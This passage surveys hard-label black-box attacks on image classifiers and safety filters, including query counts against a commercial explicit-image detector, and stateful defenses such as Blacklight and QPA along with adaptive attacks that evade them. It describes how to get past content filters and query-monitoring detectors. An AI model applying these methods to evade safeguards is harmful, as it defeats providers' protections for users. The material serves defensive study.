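Because the cosine depends on n/d, an attacker can also improve it by reducing d. QEBA, which Huichen Li and colleagues published in 2020, draws its random directions from a smaller subspace instead of from all possible changes to the picture. With 100 queries in a subspace of 1,000 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.24.

But that is the cosine with only the part of the gradient inside the subspace. The cosine with the whole gradient is that number multiplied by the share of the gradient's length that the subspace contains. A randomly chosen subspace of 1,000 dimensions contains about 8% of the length, which brings the cosine back to 0.02, so the attacker gains nothing. The attacker gains only by guessing a subspace that contains more of the gradient than a random one would. If it contained half the length, the cosine would be 0.12.

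A common guess is that the most useful subspace to search lies mostly in the low frequencies, the broad, gradual patterns of light and dark. According to *FBA2D* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), attacks on ordinary classifiers have restricted the search to about a tenth of the frequency components for this reason. *FBA2D* itself attacks detectors that try to distinguish AI-generated pictures from real ones. Low frequencies worked well for changing generated pictures, but real pictures required high frequencies too. An attacker who knows only that a filter has blocked a picture may not know which frequencies to search.

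RayS, by Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu (2020), also simplifies the search, by considering only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. It is designed for the ℓ∞ distance, which counts only the largest change to any value. The attacker can therefore change every value by that amount without increasing the distance, and the best change often does this. That still leaves 2ᵈ directions to choose from. Under Liu and colleagues' guarantee, an attacker working on a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels would need about 15 trillion random sign patterns for an even chance that one has a cosine of at least 0.1 with the gradient. The guarantee overestimates the number needed, but a direct estimate is still nearly 50 million.

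RayS searches for a direction by flipping the signs of whole blocks instead of guessing at random. It starts with every sign positive, flips one half of the image and then the other, and moves on to quarters, eighths and smaller blocks. After each flip, it uses one query to test whether the new direction still produces the wrong decision at the current distance. If it does, RayS keeps the flip and finds the new, shorter distance by binary search. Otherwise, it undoes the flip.

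In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, RayS typically needed 328 queries to reach an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. About 36% of those queries were checks, which would be enough for about 118 flips. At that point, each block would still cover about 1/64 of the picture, or 2,350 values. Coarse blocks work because the gradient often has the same sign across neighbouring pixels. RayS is worse at finding very small changes because it accepts only flips that help immediately. With a large enough query budget, HopSkipJump overtakes it.

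### From 100,000 queries to a few hundred

Debenedetti and colleagues say the original Boundary Attack needs over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. They also compared six versions of these attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier, using 500 ImageNet pictures. The table shows how many queries each version needed to reach the target median distance.

| Attack | Distance to reach | Queries |
|---|---|---|
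| OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 of 10 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 of 10 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 328 |

RayS changes every value by 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 distance of about 12. That is somewhat larger than HopSkipJump's target of 10, but RayS uses less than a fifth of the queries. These counts treat every query alike, although a service may penalize a blocked query far more than an allowed one.

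The reported number of queries for the Boundary Attack fell from over 100,000 to 4,555, but probably mostly because the two figures measure different things. The first is the number needed to find small changes reliably. The second is the number needed for the median change to reach an ℓ2 distance of 10, when about half the pictures still need larger changes. Debenedetti and colleagues also used improved settings for some attacks, taken from a 2022 paper by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini.

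Chen and colleagues' tests show how much depends on the target distance. They attacked a ResNet-50 as well, with 100 ImageNet pictures, and recorded the median ℓ2 distance after different numbers of queries:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

In these tests, the Boundary Attack made little progress in its first 5,000 queries and took longer to reach a distance of 10 than in Debenedetti and colleagues' tests. HopSkipJump reached that distance sooner, within 1,000 queries instead of 1,752. The order of the attacks can also change with the number of queries. OPT was well ahead of the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries but behind it at 20,000. The two sets of tests used different pictures, starting points and settings, so a twofold gap between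 attacks may be weak evidence of a difference between the methods themselves. HopSkipJump led the Boundary Attack and OPT in both sets.

Targeted attacks take far more queries. HopSkipJump's median distance on the same classifier was 72.0 after 1,000 queries and still 10.95 after 20,000. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, attribute the difficulty to the narrow regions in which a classifier chooses one particular class. A safety filter has only two decisions, so the attacker always needs a particular one. But if the filter allows most pictures, the allowed region is wide and a starting point is easy to find.

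Chen and colleagues also tested HopSkipJump against defended classifiers for handwritten digits. One defence, defensive distillation, trains a second model on the first model's output probabilities and leaves gradients that are of little use to some attacks. It had little effect on HopSkipJump, which doesn't use those gradients. The attack succeeded 86% of the time with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Adversarial training, which includes adversarial inputs in the training data, worked much better. With the same limit on the size of the change, HopSkipJump succeeded only 11% of the time after 50,000 queries. An attack with full access to the model succeeded 7.4% of the time, so the defence worked because the classifier made fewer mistakes near each picture, and hiding the scores added little.

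They suggested two further defences. A provider could limit the number of queries near the boundary, or add an "unknown" decision for pictures the classifier is unsure about. Every method described so far depends on finding the point where the decision flips, and both defences would make that harder.

### The 8-bit limit

In laboratory tests, the attacker usually passes the classifier colour values as decimals of almost any precision. Real services generally take ordinary image files with 8 bits per colour value, which allow 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest change to a value is then 1/255, or about 0.004.

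HopSkipJump's random steps are far smaller. When the picture is at an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the original, its formula gives a step of length 10/150,528, which changes a typical colour value by about 0.00000017, or about 1/23,000 of one level. If the picture at the boundary is already an 8-bit file, rounding removes the step, and all 100 queries upload the same picture.

An attacker could take larger steps, but changing every value by a single level already gives a step of length 1.5. The estimate relies on the boundary being almost flat over the length of the step, which is much less likely for a step that long. The binary search has a similar problem, because it can't place the picture within 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ of the boundary if the file stores only whole levels.

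RayS is better suited to 8-bit files because it changes every value by the same amount. It still can't detect small improvements, since a flip that would shorten the distance by a third of a level makes no measurable difference.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on a commercial detector of sexual images. To avoid assembling a new set of explicit pictures, they used 200 of the ImageNet pictures that another classifier had labelled as explicit with high confidence. With its search tolerance set to one level, RayS took 225 queries to reach a median distance of 32/255, four times the distance it reached on the ResNet-50 with 328 queries. The changes were noticeable, but the pictures still showed the same content.

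They thought the 8-bit limit was the likely reason, but the detector was also a different model, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. There is little other evidence from commercial services. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, earlier tests of the Boundary Attack and QEBA on such services used only three to five pictures because each attack required so many paid queries.

### Better comparisons and better starting points

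Recent work has further reduced the number of queries by cutting measurements that earlier attacks made unnecessarily. RayS measures the distance to the boundary every time it accepts a flip. Wang, Zuo and colleagues pointed out in *ADBA*, a 2025 conference paper, that the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better. ADBA tests both at the same distance. If the decision changes along only one of them, the boundary is closer in that direction and the comparison ends. If it changes along both, ADBA tries a shorter distance, and if it changes along neither, a longer one.

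The best distance to test is the median, where each arrow has a 50% chance of flipping the decision. If each arrow independently flips it with probability a, a test separates the two with probability 2a(1 − a), which reaches its maximum of ½ at a = ½. A comparison then takes an average of two tests, or four queries, since each test uses two. Measuring both distances to one part in a thousand would take about 20 queries.

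Liu and colleagues chose the starting direction by analysing the frequencies in the original picture, block by block, to find a direction to which classifiers are likely to be sensitive. This takes no queries, since the attacker already has the picture. Earlier attacks usually began with random noise, an unrelated picture or, in the case of RayS and ADBA, a direction with all its signs positive. Liu and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, their starting direction is closer to the true gradient's signs than a random one.

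They also changed how the search divides the picture. Equal blocks can cover regions where the gradient has opposite signs, so the effects of flipping such a block partly cancel. Their method divides the picture in a way that keeps the patterns in the starting direction together. They report higher success rates than earlier hard-label attacks, particularly with small query budgets, and their targets included commercial services.

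A good starting picture matters even more when one of the two decisions covers few pictures. In *FBA2D*, Chen and colleagues found that an existing attack on detectors of AI-generated pictures had a success rate close to 0% when it started from random noise, because noise rarely produced the decision the attack needed. They instead ran an attack on a substitute model, averaged the pictures from successive rounds, and started from the average if it also fooled the target detector. If it didn't, they started from a picture in the other class, which is always a valid starting point but is usually further from the original.

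From that point on, their search uses a triangle whose corners are the original picture, the current adversarial picture and a candidate for the next one. The angle at the candidate is α, and the angle at the original is β.

 The law of sines then gives

new distance = old distance × sin(α + β) / sin α.

With α at 90 degrees, a candidate that still fools the detector shortens the distance by about 2% if it turns 11 degrees and by 13% if it turns 30 degrees. Larger turns shorten the distance more but are less likely to fool the detector, so the method keeps adjusting α based on how often its candidates succeed.

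### Edits made with diffusion models

All of these attacks try to keep the change to the pixels small. *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) allows larger changes as long as the result looks like a natural photograph. A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise in many small steps. Adding a moderate amount of noise to an existing picture and letting the model remove it produces a picture that resembles the original but differs in colour, texture or detail, and these differences vary with the noise added.

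AdvDiffEdit searches for noise that makes the classifier decide wrongly. In each round, it tries up to 50 random noise patterns and queries the classifier with a quick preview of each finished picture. When a preview changes the decision, the method adjusts the noise to bring the preview closer to the original while keeping the change. It then removes the noise in full and queries the classifier with the finished picture. If this undoes the change, it starts another round with less noise. The attack takes about 1,000 queries per picture.

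AdvDiffEdit changed a ResNet-50's decision on 96.8% of pictures. Its average ℓ2 distance was 62.1, or about 41 levels per colour value, so rounding to 8 bits should hardly affect it. Wang and Cullina compare this with 71.4 for HopSkipJump and 79.6 for the Boundary Attack after 1,000 queries. But Chen and colleagues' own tests of HopSkipJump gave much smaller median distances for untargeted attacks, 9.75 and 36.86. Wang and Cullina describe their experiments as untargeted, yet their figures for the two older attacks are much closer to Chen and colleagues' targeted results. AdvDiffEdit's apparent advantage in pixel distance may therefore come from an unequal comparison.

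AdvDiffEdit's pictures do look more natural by one common measure, the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when a set of pictures more closely matches a reference set. AdvDiffEdit scored 68.2, compared with 115 for HopSkipJump with 5,000 queries and 126 for the Boundary Attack with 20,000. But its pictures differ more from the originals on LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person. It scored 0.144, compared with 0.043 for HopSkipJump and 0.052 for the Boundary Attack.

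The success rate also depends heavily on how much the model may alter the picture. Without the step that adjusts the noise, the success rate was 5.6% when Wang and Cullina capped the noise at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, 75.4% at 0.5 and 97.3% at 0.6. They counted every changed decision as a success, but stronger edits are more likely to change what the picture shows, in which case the classifier may be right to change its decision.

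Pictures that AdvDiffEdit made using the ResNet-50 also fooled three other models 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 7–8% for HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack. Here too, some of the pictures may have changed enough that any good classifier would give a new answer. If most still show the original content, an attacker could send the 1,000 queries to a substitute model instead of the target. However, Wang and Cullina's classifiers all sort pictures into the same ImageNet classes, and a private safety filter may have less in common with the attacker's model.

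## 2019–2026: detecting attacks from the history of queries

An attacker who follows a classifier's decision boundary has to send many nearly identical pictures to estimate which way the boundary faces and to find the exact point where the decision flips. Each picture looks like an ordinary photograph on its own, but a defender who keeps a record of queries can see the same photograph arriving hundreds of times with invisible changes.

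*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that, in the attacks it examined on ImageNet pictures, consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two pictures chosen at random. Stateful detection therefore looks for queries that are much too similar to earlier ones.

Detection based on query history can't catch an attacker who prepares on a substitute model and sends the target only the finished picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) suggested adversarial training as a defense against such attacks. In the paper's test, this cut the classifier's error rate on one set of transferred adversarial inputs from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised its error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

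### A separate history for each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner assumed a service where every user needs an account, and opening one requires something like a phone number or a valid credit card. Their detector keeps a separate history for each account, storing 256 numbers for each picture instead of the picture itself. A neural network called a similarity encoder produces these numbers, which are similar for pictures that look alike.

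Raw pixel distances would be easier to fool, because a change that a person barely notices can make them large. Adding 0.05 to every value of a 32-by-32 colour picture only brightens it slightly, but moves it an ℓ2 distance of 2.77. To teach the encoder to ignore such changes, Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs of pictures. For a picture and a shifted, rotated or brightened copy, with encodings e₁ and e₂, training reduces ‖e₁ − e₂‖². For two unrelated pictures with encodings e₃ and e₄, it reduces

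max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²),

which pushes the encodings apart until the distance between them is m and then has no further effect.

When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar queries in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags an attack. The threshold is low enough that only 0.1% of the training pictures would be flagged if they arrived in random order. After detecting an attack, the provider clears the history and bans the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to tell which query triggered the detector.

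The test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The attacker tried to get each picture classified as a particular wrong class and could change no pixel value by more than 0.05. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and set off the detector 288 times. A hard-label version of NES, which estimates the gradient from random samples around a picture, took 325,200 queries and set it off 6,377 times. Both attacks always succeeded if the attacker opened a new account after each ban, so the defence works only by forcing the attacker to open many accounts.

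Both results come to one detection per 51 queries. The detector can't catch an attack sooner, because it needs 50 earlier queries for its average and each new account starts with an empty history. An undisguised attack therefore needs about one account per 51 queries, so attacks that use fewer queries need fewer accounts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) completed six attacks on the same kind of detector with an average of 2 to 21 accounts each. The Boundary Attack took 14 accounts instead of 288, mostly because it accepted any wrong class and finished in 680 queries.

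Chen and colleagues also tried attacks that disguised each query by altering the picture before sending it. The alterations usually hindered the attack as well as the detector. The most successful version, which used a neural network to alter the pictures, succeeded 76% of the time and set off the detector 97 times on average. It would have set off the detector only 12 times if the detector had measured raw pixel distances instead of using the encoder.

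A ban also gives the attacker information about the detector, which Chen and colleagues estimate at no more than about 5.6 bits per account. If the provider delays the ban until the account's query count reaches the next power of two, the maximum falls to about 4.4 bits, but an attacker might then need only half as many accounts.

Storing a long query history is cheap. At 1,800 queries a minute, then the limit for Google's image-recognition service, a user could send 10.8 million queries in 100 hours. The encodings of those queries would fill 5.5 gigabytes and cost $0.14 a month to store. With a history that long, an attacker who wanted to keep using one account would need over a year to finish an attack that would otherwise cause 97 detections.

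### One history for everyone

Li and colleagues assumed that attackers can get as many accounts as they like. Their system, Blacklight, compares each query with recent queries from all accounts and rejects it if it matches one of them. False alarms do less harm because Blacklight doesn't ban accounts. If every harmless query had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, someone who sent 1,000 of them would have about one query rejected under Blacklight, but a 63% chance of losing an account under a policy of immediate bans.

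Blacklight gives each picture a fingerprint so that it can compare pictures quickly. It first rounds the colour values into bands 50 levels wide, which removes most tiny changes. Then it lays the values out in a row and hashes every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for ImageNet pictures), using a secret random number so that attackers can't compute the hashes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so it has 3,053 runs. The fingerprint is the first 50 hashes in numerical order. Because hashes behave like random numbers, this is effectively a random sample of the picture, but the same picture always gives the same sample.

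Blacklight rejects a query if it shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any stored fingerprint. Two pictures with 80% of their runs in common share about 40 hashes, and two with 20% in common share about 10. HopSkipJump's random steps are so small that each moves, on average, fewer than one value in a 224-by-224 picture into another band, so the fingerprint hardly changes.

Comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes on a six-core server. Blacklight compares hashed fingerprints of the images instead, and can search 100,000 of them in a few milliseconds. Each fingerprint consists of 50 hashes of 32 bytes, so a million fingerprints take up 1.6 gigabytes, which Li and colleagues round up to 2.

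In tests of five attacks on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Blacklight detected every attack, usually within seven queries, though it needed 19 to 48 to detect the Boundary Attack. It caught more than 95% of the queries in each kind of attack except the Boundary Attack, where it caught 62% to 95%. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures caused a false alarm. When Blacklight rejected every query it caught, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

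On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues also ran the per-account detector against attackers who simply carried on after each detection. These are the results for the three hard-label attacks:

| Attack | Queries caught, per-account detector | Queries caught, Blacklight | Attack success, per-account detector | Attack success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, hard-label | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
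| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The per-account detector can catch at most one query in 51, or about 2%, because it clears the history each time it catches one. Its protection comes from the price of a new account, which this comparison sets at zero. If accounts are expensive, the table understates how well the detector works.

Blacklight does more than slow the attacker down. HopSkipJump needed a median of 957 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. If Blacklight had withheld 96.4% of the answers at random, an attacker could have collected 957 answers with about 27,000 queries. The attacks failed even with 100,000, probably because Blacklight withheld the answers to closely spaced queries, which the attacks need most.

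Blacklight clears its store periodically, for example once a day. Li and colleagues calculated that an attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next daily reset would need about three years to finish with HopSkipJump, and longer with the other attacks.

Detection also got worse when the attacker could change the picture more. When the limit on the size of the change was four times the usual one, Blacklight detected only 40% of HopSkipJump and Boundary attacks on CIFAR-10. Lowering the matching threshold from 25 hashes to 15 brought detection of the Boundary Attack back to 95%, but it didn't improve detection of HopSkipJump and it raised the false positive rate to 0.74%. This matters for attacks that don't try to keep the change small, such as the diffusion-model edits described earlier.

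### What happened when attacks adapted

A detector's rejections also give the attacker yes-or-no answers about whether a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues found that an attacker can use these answers to learn how similar queries can be without being rejected. They adapted six attacks to do this and tested them on four defences, including the per-account detector, Blacklight and PIHA, which resembles Blacklight but computes its fingerprints from smoothed colour patterns.

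For each defence, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on some dataset. The most successful attack against Blacklight on each of three image datasets was a version of NES that also used the classifier's scores. Attacks that used only hard-label feedback succeeded between 38% and 98% of the time. HopSkipJump succeeded 82% of the time on CIFAR-10, 50% on ImageNet and 77% on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces. The same attacks had all failed against Blacklight without the adaptation.

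The adapted attacks still needed more queries than attacks on an undefended classifier. At commercial prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, Feng and colleagues estimated the extra cost at less than $1 in some cases and about $18 in the worst case. Making Blacklight stricter didn't stop the attacks. In one test, doing so raised its false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million pictures, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

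### The trade-off between catching attackers and rejecting users

If attackers make their queries less similar to one another, a defender can accept weaker similarity as a match, but more ordinary pictures will then match too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes this trade-off mathematically.

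Their simplest detector rounds each of a picture's d values to the nearest whole number and catches a query if the result is identical to that of an earlier query. Each ordinary picture lies near its own whole-number point, and a false positive occurs when one strays far enough to round to a different point. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to every value. If α_fp is the false-positive rate, the probability α_det of catching the attacker's query satisfies

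α_det ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))ᵈ (1 − α_fp),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The limit falls when the defender allows fewer false positives or the attacker adds more noise.

This bound is correct but far looser than it needs to be. The first bracket is the probability that the noise moves one value by more than 0.5, and its dth power is the probability that it moves every value that far. A single such value is enough to change the rounded picture, so the same argument gives a tighter bound:

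α_det ≤ 1 − [1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)ᵈ] (1 − α_fp).

With 100 values and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the tighter bound allows almost perfect detection at β = 0.1 but only 29% at β = 0.2. The original bound allows nearly 100% detection in both cases.

A second theorem covers detectors that compare features of pictures and catch any query whose features lie within a distance τ of an earlier query's. It assumes that two pictures a distance r apart always have features between K_L r and K_U r apart. A caught query must then lie within τ/K_L of an earlier one. If ordinary pictures are M apart on average, τ can't exceed K_U M/(1 − α_fp) without causing too many false positives. Putting the two together gives

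α_det ≤ Pr[‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − α_fp)],

where δ is the attacker's noise. Since K_U/K_L is at least 1, this limits detection only if the noise is at least about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures. The attack queries that Li and colleagues measured were much closer together. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an almost perfect detector for such attacks, and only experiments can show how severe the trade-off is in practice.

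Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million pictures. Both detectors caught more attack queries only when they also produced more false positives, and this trade-off worsened as the queries spread out. On ImageNet, both performed poorly once the noise exceeded 0.01, or about 2.5 levels per colour value. But spreading the queries out also gave the attacker a less useful gradient.

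When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most detections are wrong. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an attack, and a detector flags 95% of attack queries and 0.1% of the rest. About 91% of the queries it flags are then harmless.

### Looking at whole sequences

Blacklight and PIHA look only at the most similar earlier query. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed QPA, a system that examines how a whole group of queries is connected. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity is above a minimum. Over time, an attack produces a large connected group with a repeating shape, as the attacker sends many queries similar to one picture, then moves to a new picture and starts again. Ordinary queries mostly stay unconnected or form small, irregular groups.

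QPA scores each group of queries by adding up the similarities along all its links. The score grows with the size of the group, so an attacker who makes each pair of queries less similar can still end up with a high score. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a neural network then analyzes the shape of any group with more than 15 queries. QPA keeps the 20 highest-scoring groups in memory, moves the rest to disk and resets everything once a day.

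Adapted attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time on average against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. QPA did worst on CIFAR-10, where two adapted attacks succeeded 18% and 20% of the time. Li and colleagues explain that some of these attacks finished within ten queries, too few for QPA to detect a pattern. QPA took about 20 queries to detect an unadapted attack, while Blacklight and PIHA took about five.

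QPA's average false-positive rate was 0.04%, compared with 0.77% for Blacklight, but Blacklight's average depends heavily on one result of 13% on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, QPA often had the higher rate. Its advantage is much clearer when harmless queries resemble one another. Li, Zhang and colleagues used each frame of 100 randomly chosen videos of faces as a separate query and found false-positive rates of 31.68% for Blacklight, 23.66% for PIHA and 0.23% for QPA.

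*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) detects attacks using the classifier's scores, which the defender has even if users see only the decision. The first phase uses a randomized fingerprint to group similar queries, with a loose threshold that lets in many harmless ones. The second phase takes the class assigned to the first image in a group and tracks the score for that class from query to query. The score should drift during an attack, because each query depends on earlier answers, but rise and fall without a pattern in a harmless series of camera stills.

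Lee, Fang and Chang look for drift with the Ljung–Box test. For n scores, it computes

Q = n(n + 2) Σ ρₖ² / (n − k),

where ρₖ is the correlation between scores k queries apart, and the sum runs over a chosen number of gaps. A large Q is unlikely if the scores are independent of one another. The detector reports an attack if the probability of such a large Q by chance is below 2.5%, and it waits until a group has at least 15 queries.

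The test used 100 sequences of each type, with 50 queries in each sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector identified as attacks on the ImageNet classifier. The tuned version of Blacklight has settings chosen for the highest overall accuracy.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 18 | 0 | 0 |
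| Noisy copies of one picture | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, the two-phase detector again made no mistakes. It used at most about 25 megabytes of memory. In a separate test on mixed streams of queries, Lee and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 6% on ImageNet. These results are harder to interpret than those for separate sequences, because the paper defines both rates as shares of the queries caught, and by that definition they should add up to 100%.

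Lee and colleagues' adapted attacks never succeeded against the first phase within 50,000 queries, but this test may have been too easy for the defense to pass. Their adapted attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although Feng and colleagues' adapted HopSkipJump had beaten Blacklight on that dataset 82% of the time, using 1,615 queries on average.

### Would it work for image generators?

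All of these evaluations tested defenses for classifiers, and none involved an image generator. Chen, Carlini and Wagner noted that other applications would need their own similarity encoders, and the Blacklight paper left language to future work. A generator's provider would also have to decide whether to compare prompts, uploaded pictures or generated pictures.

Prompts are the most obvious thing to compare, but ordinary users repeat them too. Someone may resubmit a prompt to get a different picture, or change one word at a time. If a user sent the same prompt ten times, Blacklight's rule would reject nine of the requests. The 50-neighbour rule would not act until the 51st request, and QPA would ignore a group of ten. A designer who made 60 variations for a client could lose their account under the 50-neighbour rule. The closest evidence is the test on video frames, where matching pairs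 of queries caused false alarms for about a quarter to a third of harmless queries.

Exact text matching would also miss an attacker who rewords the whole prompt. Comparing embeddings could catch the rewording, but it would also match more revisions by honest users.

Uploaded pictures are closer to what the researchers tested. Someone editing a photograph may upload it many times with different instructions, and all those uploads have the same fingerprint. A defender could check the picture and the instruction together, and treat tiny changes to the picture under the same instruction as more suspicious than different instructions for an unchanged picture. However, some programs compress or resize a file each time they save it, so small differences between uploads can be innocent.

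A provider could compare generated images to detect when an attacker keeps seeking the same prohibited content with differently worded prompts. The provider has an advantage here because it can examine the blocked images and the attacker can't. Blacklight's fingerprints would be of little use, since two images from the same prompt rarely share long runs of pixels, so the provider would need an encoder that recognizes similar content. The provider would also have no image to compare when a prompt filter refuses a request before the generator runs.

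Tracking the output checker's scores over time might distinguish an attack from simple repetition. If a user resubmits one prompt with new random seeds, the scores should vary without a trend. But when the filter wrongly blocks a harmless request, an honest user may soften the wording step by step until it passes, and the scores would drift down as they might in an attack. None of the harmless sequences in Lee and colleagues' tests came from users reacting to refusals, so a test on a generator would have to include such sequences.

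## 2019–2026: randomized decisions and the repeats needed to average them out

With stateful detection, a provider withholds answers from an attacker whose queries look related. The provider can instead answer every query but make the answers less reliable by drawing the filter's threshold at random. An image generator's answers are already partly random because the seed changes.

### Two sources of one probability

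Both kinds of randomness act through the block probability. If the threshold T is random as well as the seed, the earlier formula becomes

p(u) = Pr[s(G(u, z)) ≥ T],

taken over the seed z and the threshold together. A score that comes out 0.03 higher by chance has the same effect as a threshold that comes out 0.03 lower.

If the score is fixed and the threshold T is equally likely to fall anywhere in a band of width 0.2, raising the score by 0.01 within that band raises the block probability by 0.01/0.2, or 5 percentage points. A generator with a fixed threshold can behave almost identically if its scores for the same prompt vary. For example, if those scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, raising the average score by 0.01 when it is near the threshold also adds about 5 points.

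To tell apart two inputs with block probabilities of 50% and 55%, an attacker can submit each one n times and compare the shares blocked. The standard error of the difference is

√[(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45)/n] ≈ 0.705/√n.

The true difference of 0.05 equals two standard errors when n is about 800 repeats of each input, or 1,600 queries per comparison. The attacker would still rank the two inputs wrongly about 2% of the time. In the middle of a band of width w, detecting a score difference of Δ at this accuracy takes roughly 2(w/Δ)² repeats of each input, so doubling the width or halving the difference quadruples the number of repeats.

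The edges of the band take far fewer queries to find. The filter never blocks a picture that scores just below the band, but it has a 5% chance of blocking one that scores 0.01 inside it, so 59 queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one block. The smooth curve in the Philips patent was meant to remove this weakness.

A random threshold helps a provider less if the generator's scores already vary. If their standard deviation is 0.08, adding the random band lowers the slope of the block rate from about 5 percentage points per 0.01 of score to about 3.9, so the attacker needs only about 1.6 times as many repeats.

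### Recovering from a wrong answer

On the same line of 1,000 steps from blocked pictures to allowed ones, the change might come at step 300. If the answer at step 500 randomly comes back "blocked" instead of "allowed", an ordinary binary search ends next to step 500, even if every later answer is correct.

A search can recover from a wrong answer if it keeps a probability for every possible position of the boundary instead of discarding any. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. After the false "blocked" at step 500, the search gives the second half a probability of 90% and the first half 10%. It next tests the point that splits the total probability evenly, around step 722. The correct answer there, "allowed", raises the first half's probability to 18%. Two more correct answers, near steps 599 and 530, raise it to 32% and then 58%, so the next test falls back in the correct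 half. At this error rate, each answer provides about 0.53 bits of information instead of one, so the search takes roughly twice as many queries.

In practice, the attacker doesn't know the error rate, and it isn't the same everywhere. Answers far from the boundary may be almost certain while answers close to it are nearly coin tosses. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, handled this by assuming that the probability of the original decision follows an S-shaped curve along the line from the adversarial picture to the original:

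Pr(original decision at x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(k(x − z)).

Here σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, z is the boundary's position (the point where the probability is one half), k is the steepness, and ε is a background error rate that applies even far from the boundary. The search starts by treating all values of z, k and ε in a chosen range as equally likely. At each step, it tests the point where the answer is expected to be most informative about them, then updates their probabilities. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted a classifier's real probabilities along such lines, they found a curve of this shape for almost all the pictures they checked.

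### Averaging over directions instead of repeats

An attacker who wants a gradient has no need to measure any single score difference precisely. HopSkipJump combines the answers at many random points around one picture, so the errors in those answers partly cancel. For n random directions in d dimensions, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues estimate the cosine between the attacker's estimate and the true direction as

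cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(nα²)).

The number α measures how strongly an answer depends on the part of the step that leads across the boundary. At a sharp boundary, α² is 2/π, which gives the earlier cosine formula for HopSkipJump. Flipping each answer with probability ε multiplies α by 1 − 2ε. To keep the same accuracy, the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many queries, which is 1.23 times as many when 5% of answers are flipped and 1.56 times as many when 10% are.

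The same formula applies to the threshold band of width 0.2. If a random step typically changes the score by 0.01, α falls from about 0.8 to 0.1 and the attacker needs about 64 times as many queries. HopSkipJump's first round would grow from 100 queries to about 6,400, each in a new direction. Measuring 100 directions 800 times each would take 80,000 queries. A new direction always improves the average at least as much as a repeat does, so the attacker has no reason to submit the same picture twice.

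Larger steps reduce the number of queries much further. If a typical step changes the score by 0.05, the attacker needs only about 2.8 times as many queries as at a sharp threshold, or 280 instead of 100. But the boundary's curvature limits how large the steps can be.

### What PopSkipJump found

PopSkipJump combines the noise-tolerant search with a calculation of how many directions to test. In each round, it works out the cosine that HopSkipJump would reach without any noise. It then uses its estimates of z, k and ε to find the number of queries that gives the same cosine on the noisy classifier:

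n ≈ C²/(1 − C²) × (d − 1)/α²,

where C is the cosine it wants. Locating the boundary more precisely raises α and reduces n, so the search continues only while its extra queries save at least as many in the gradient step. As the noise disappears, the method's query count approaches HopSkipJump's.

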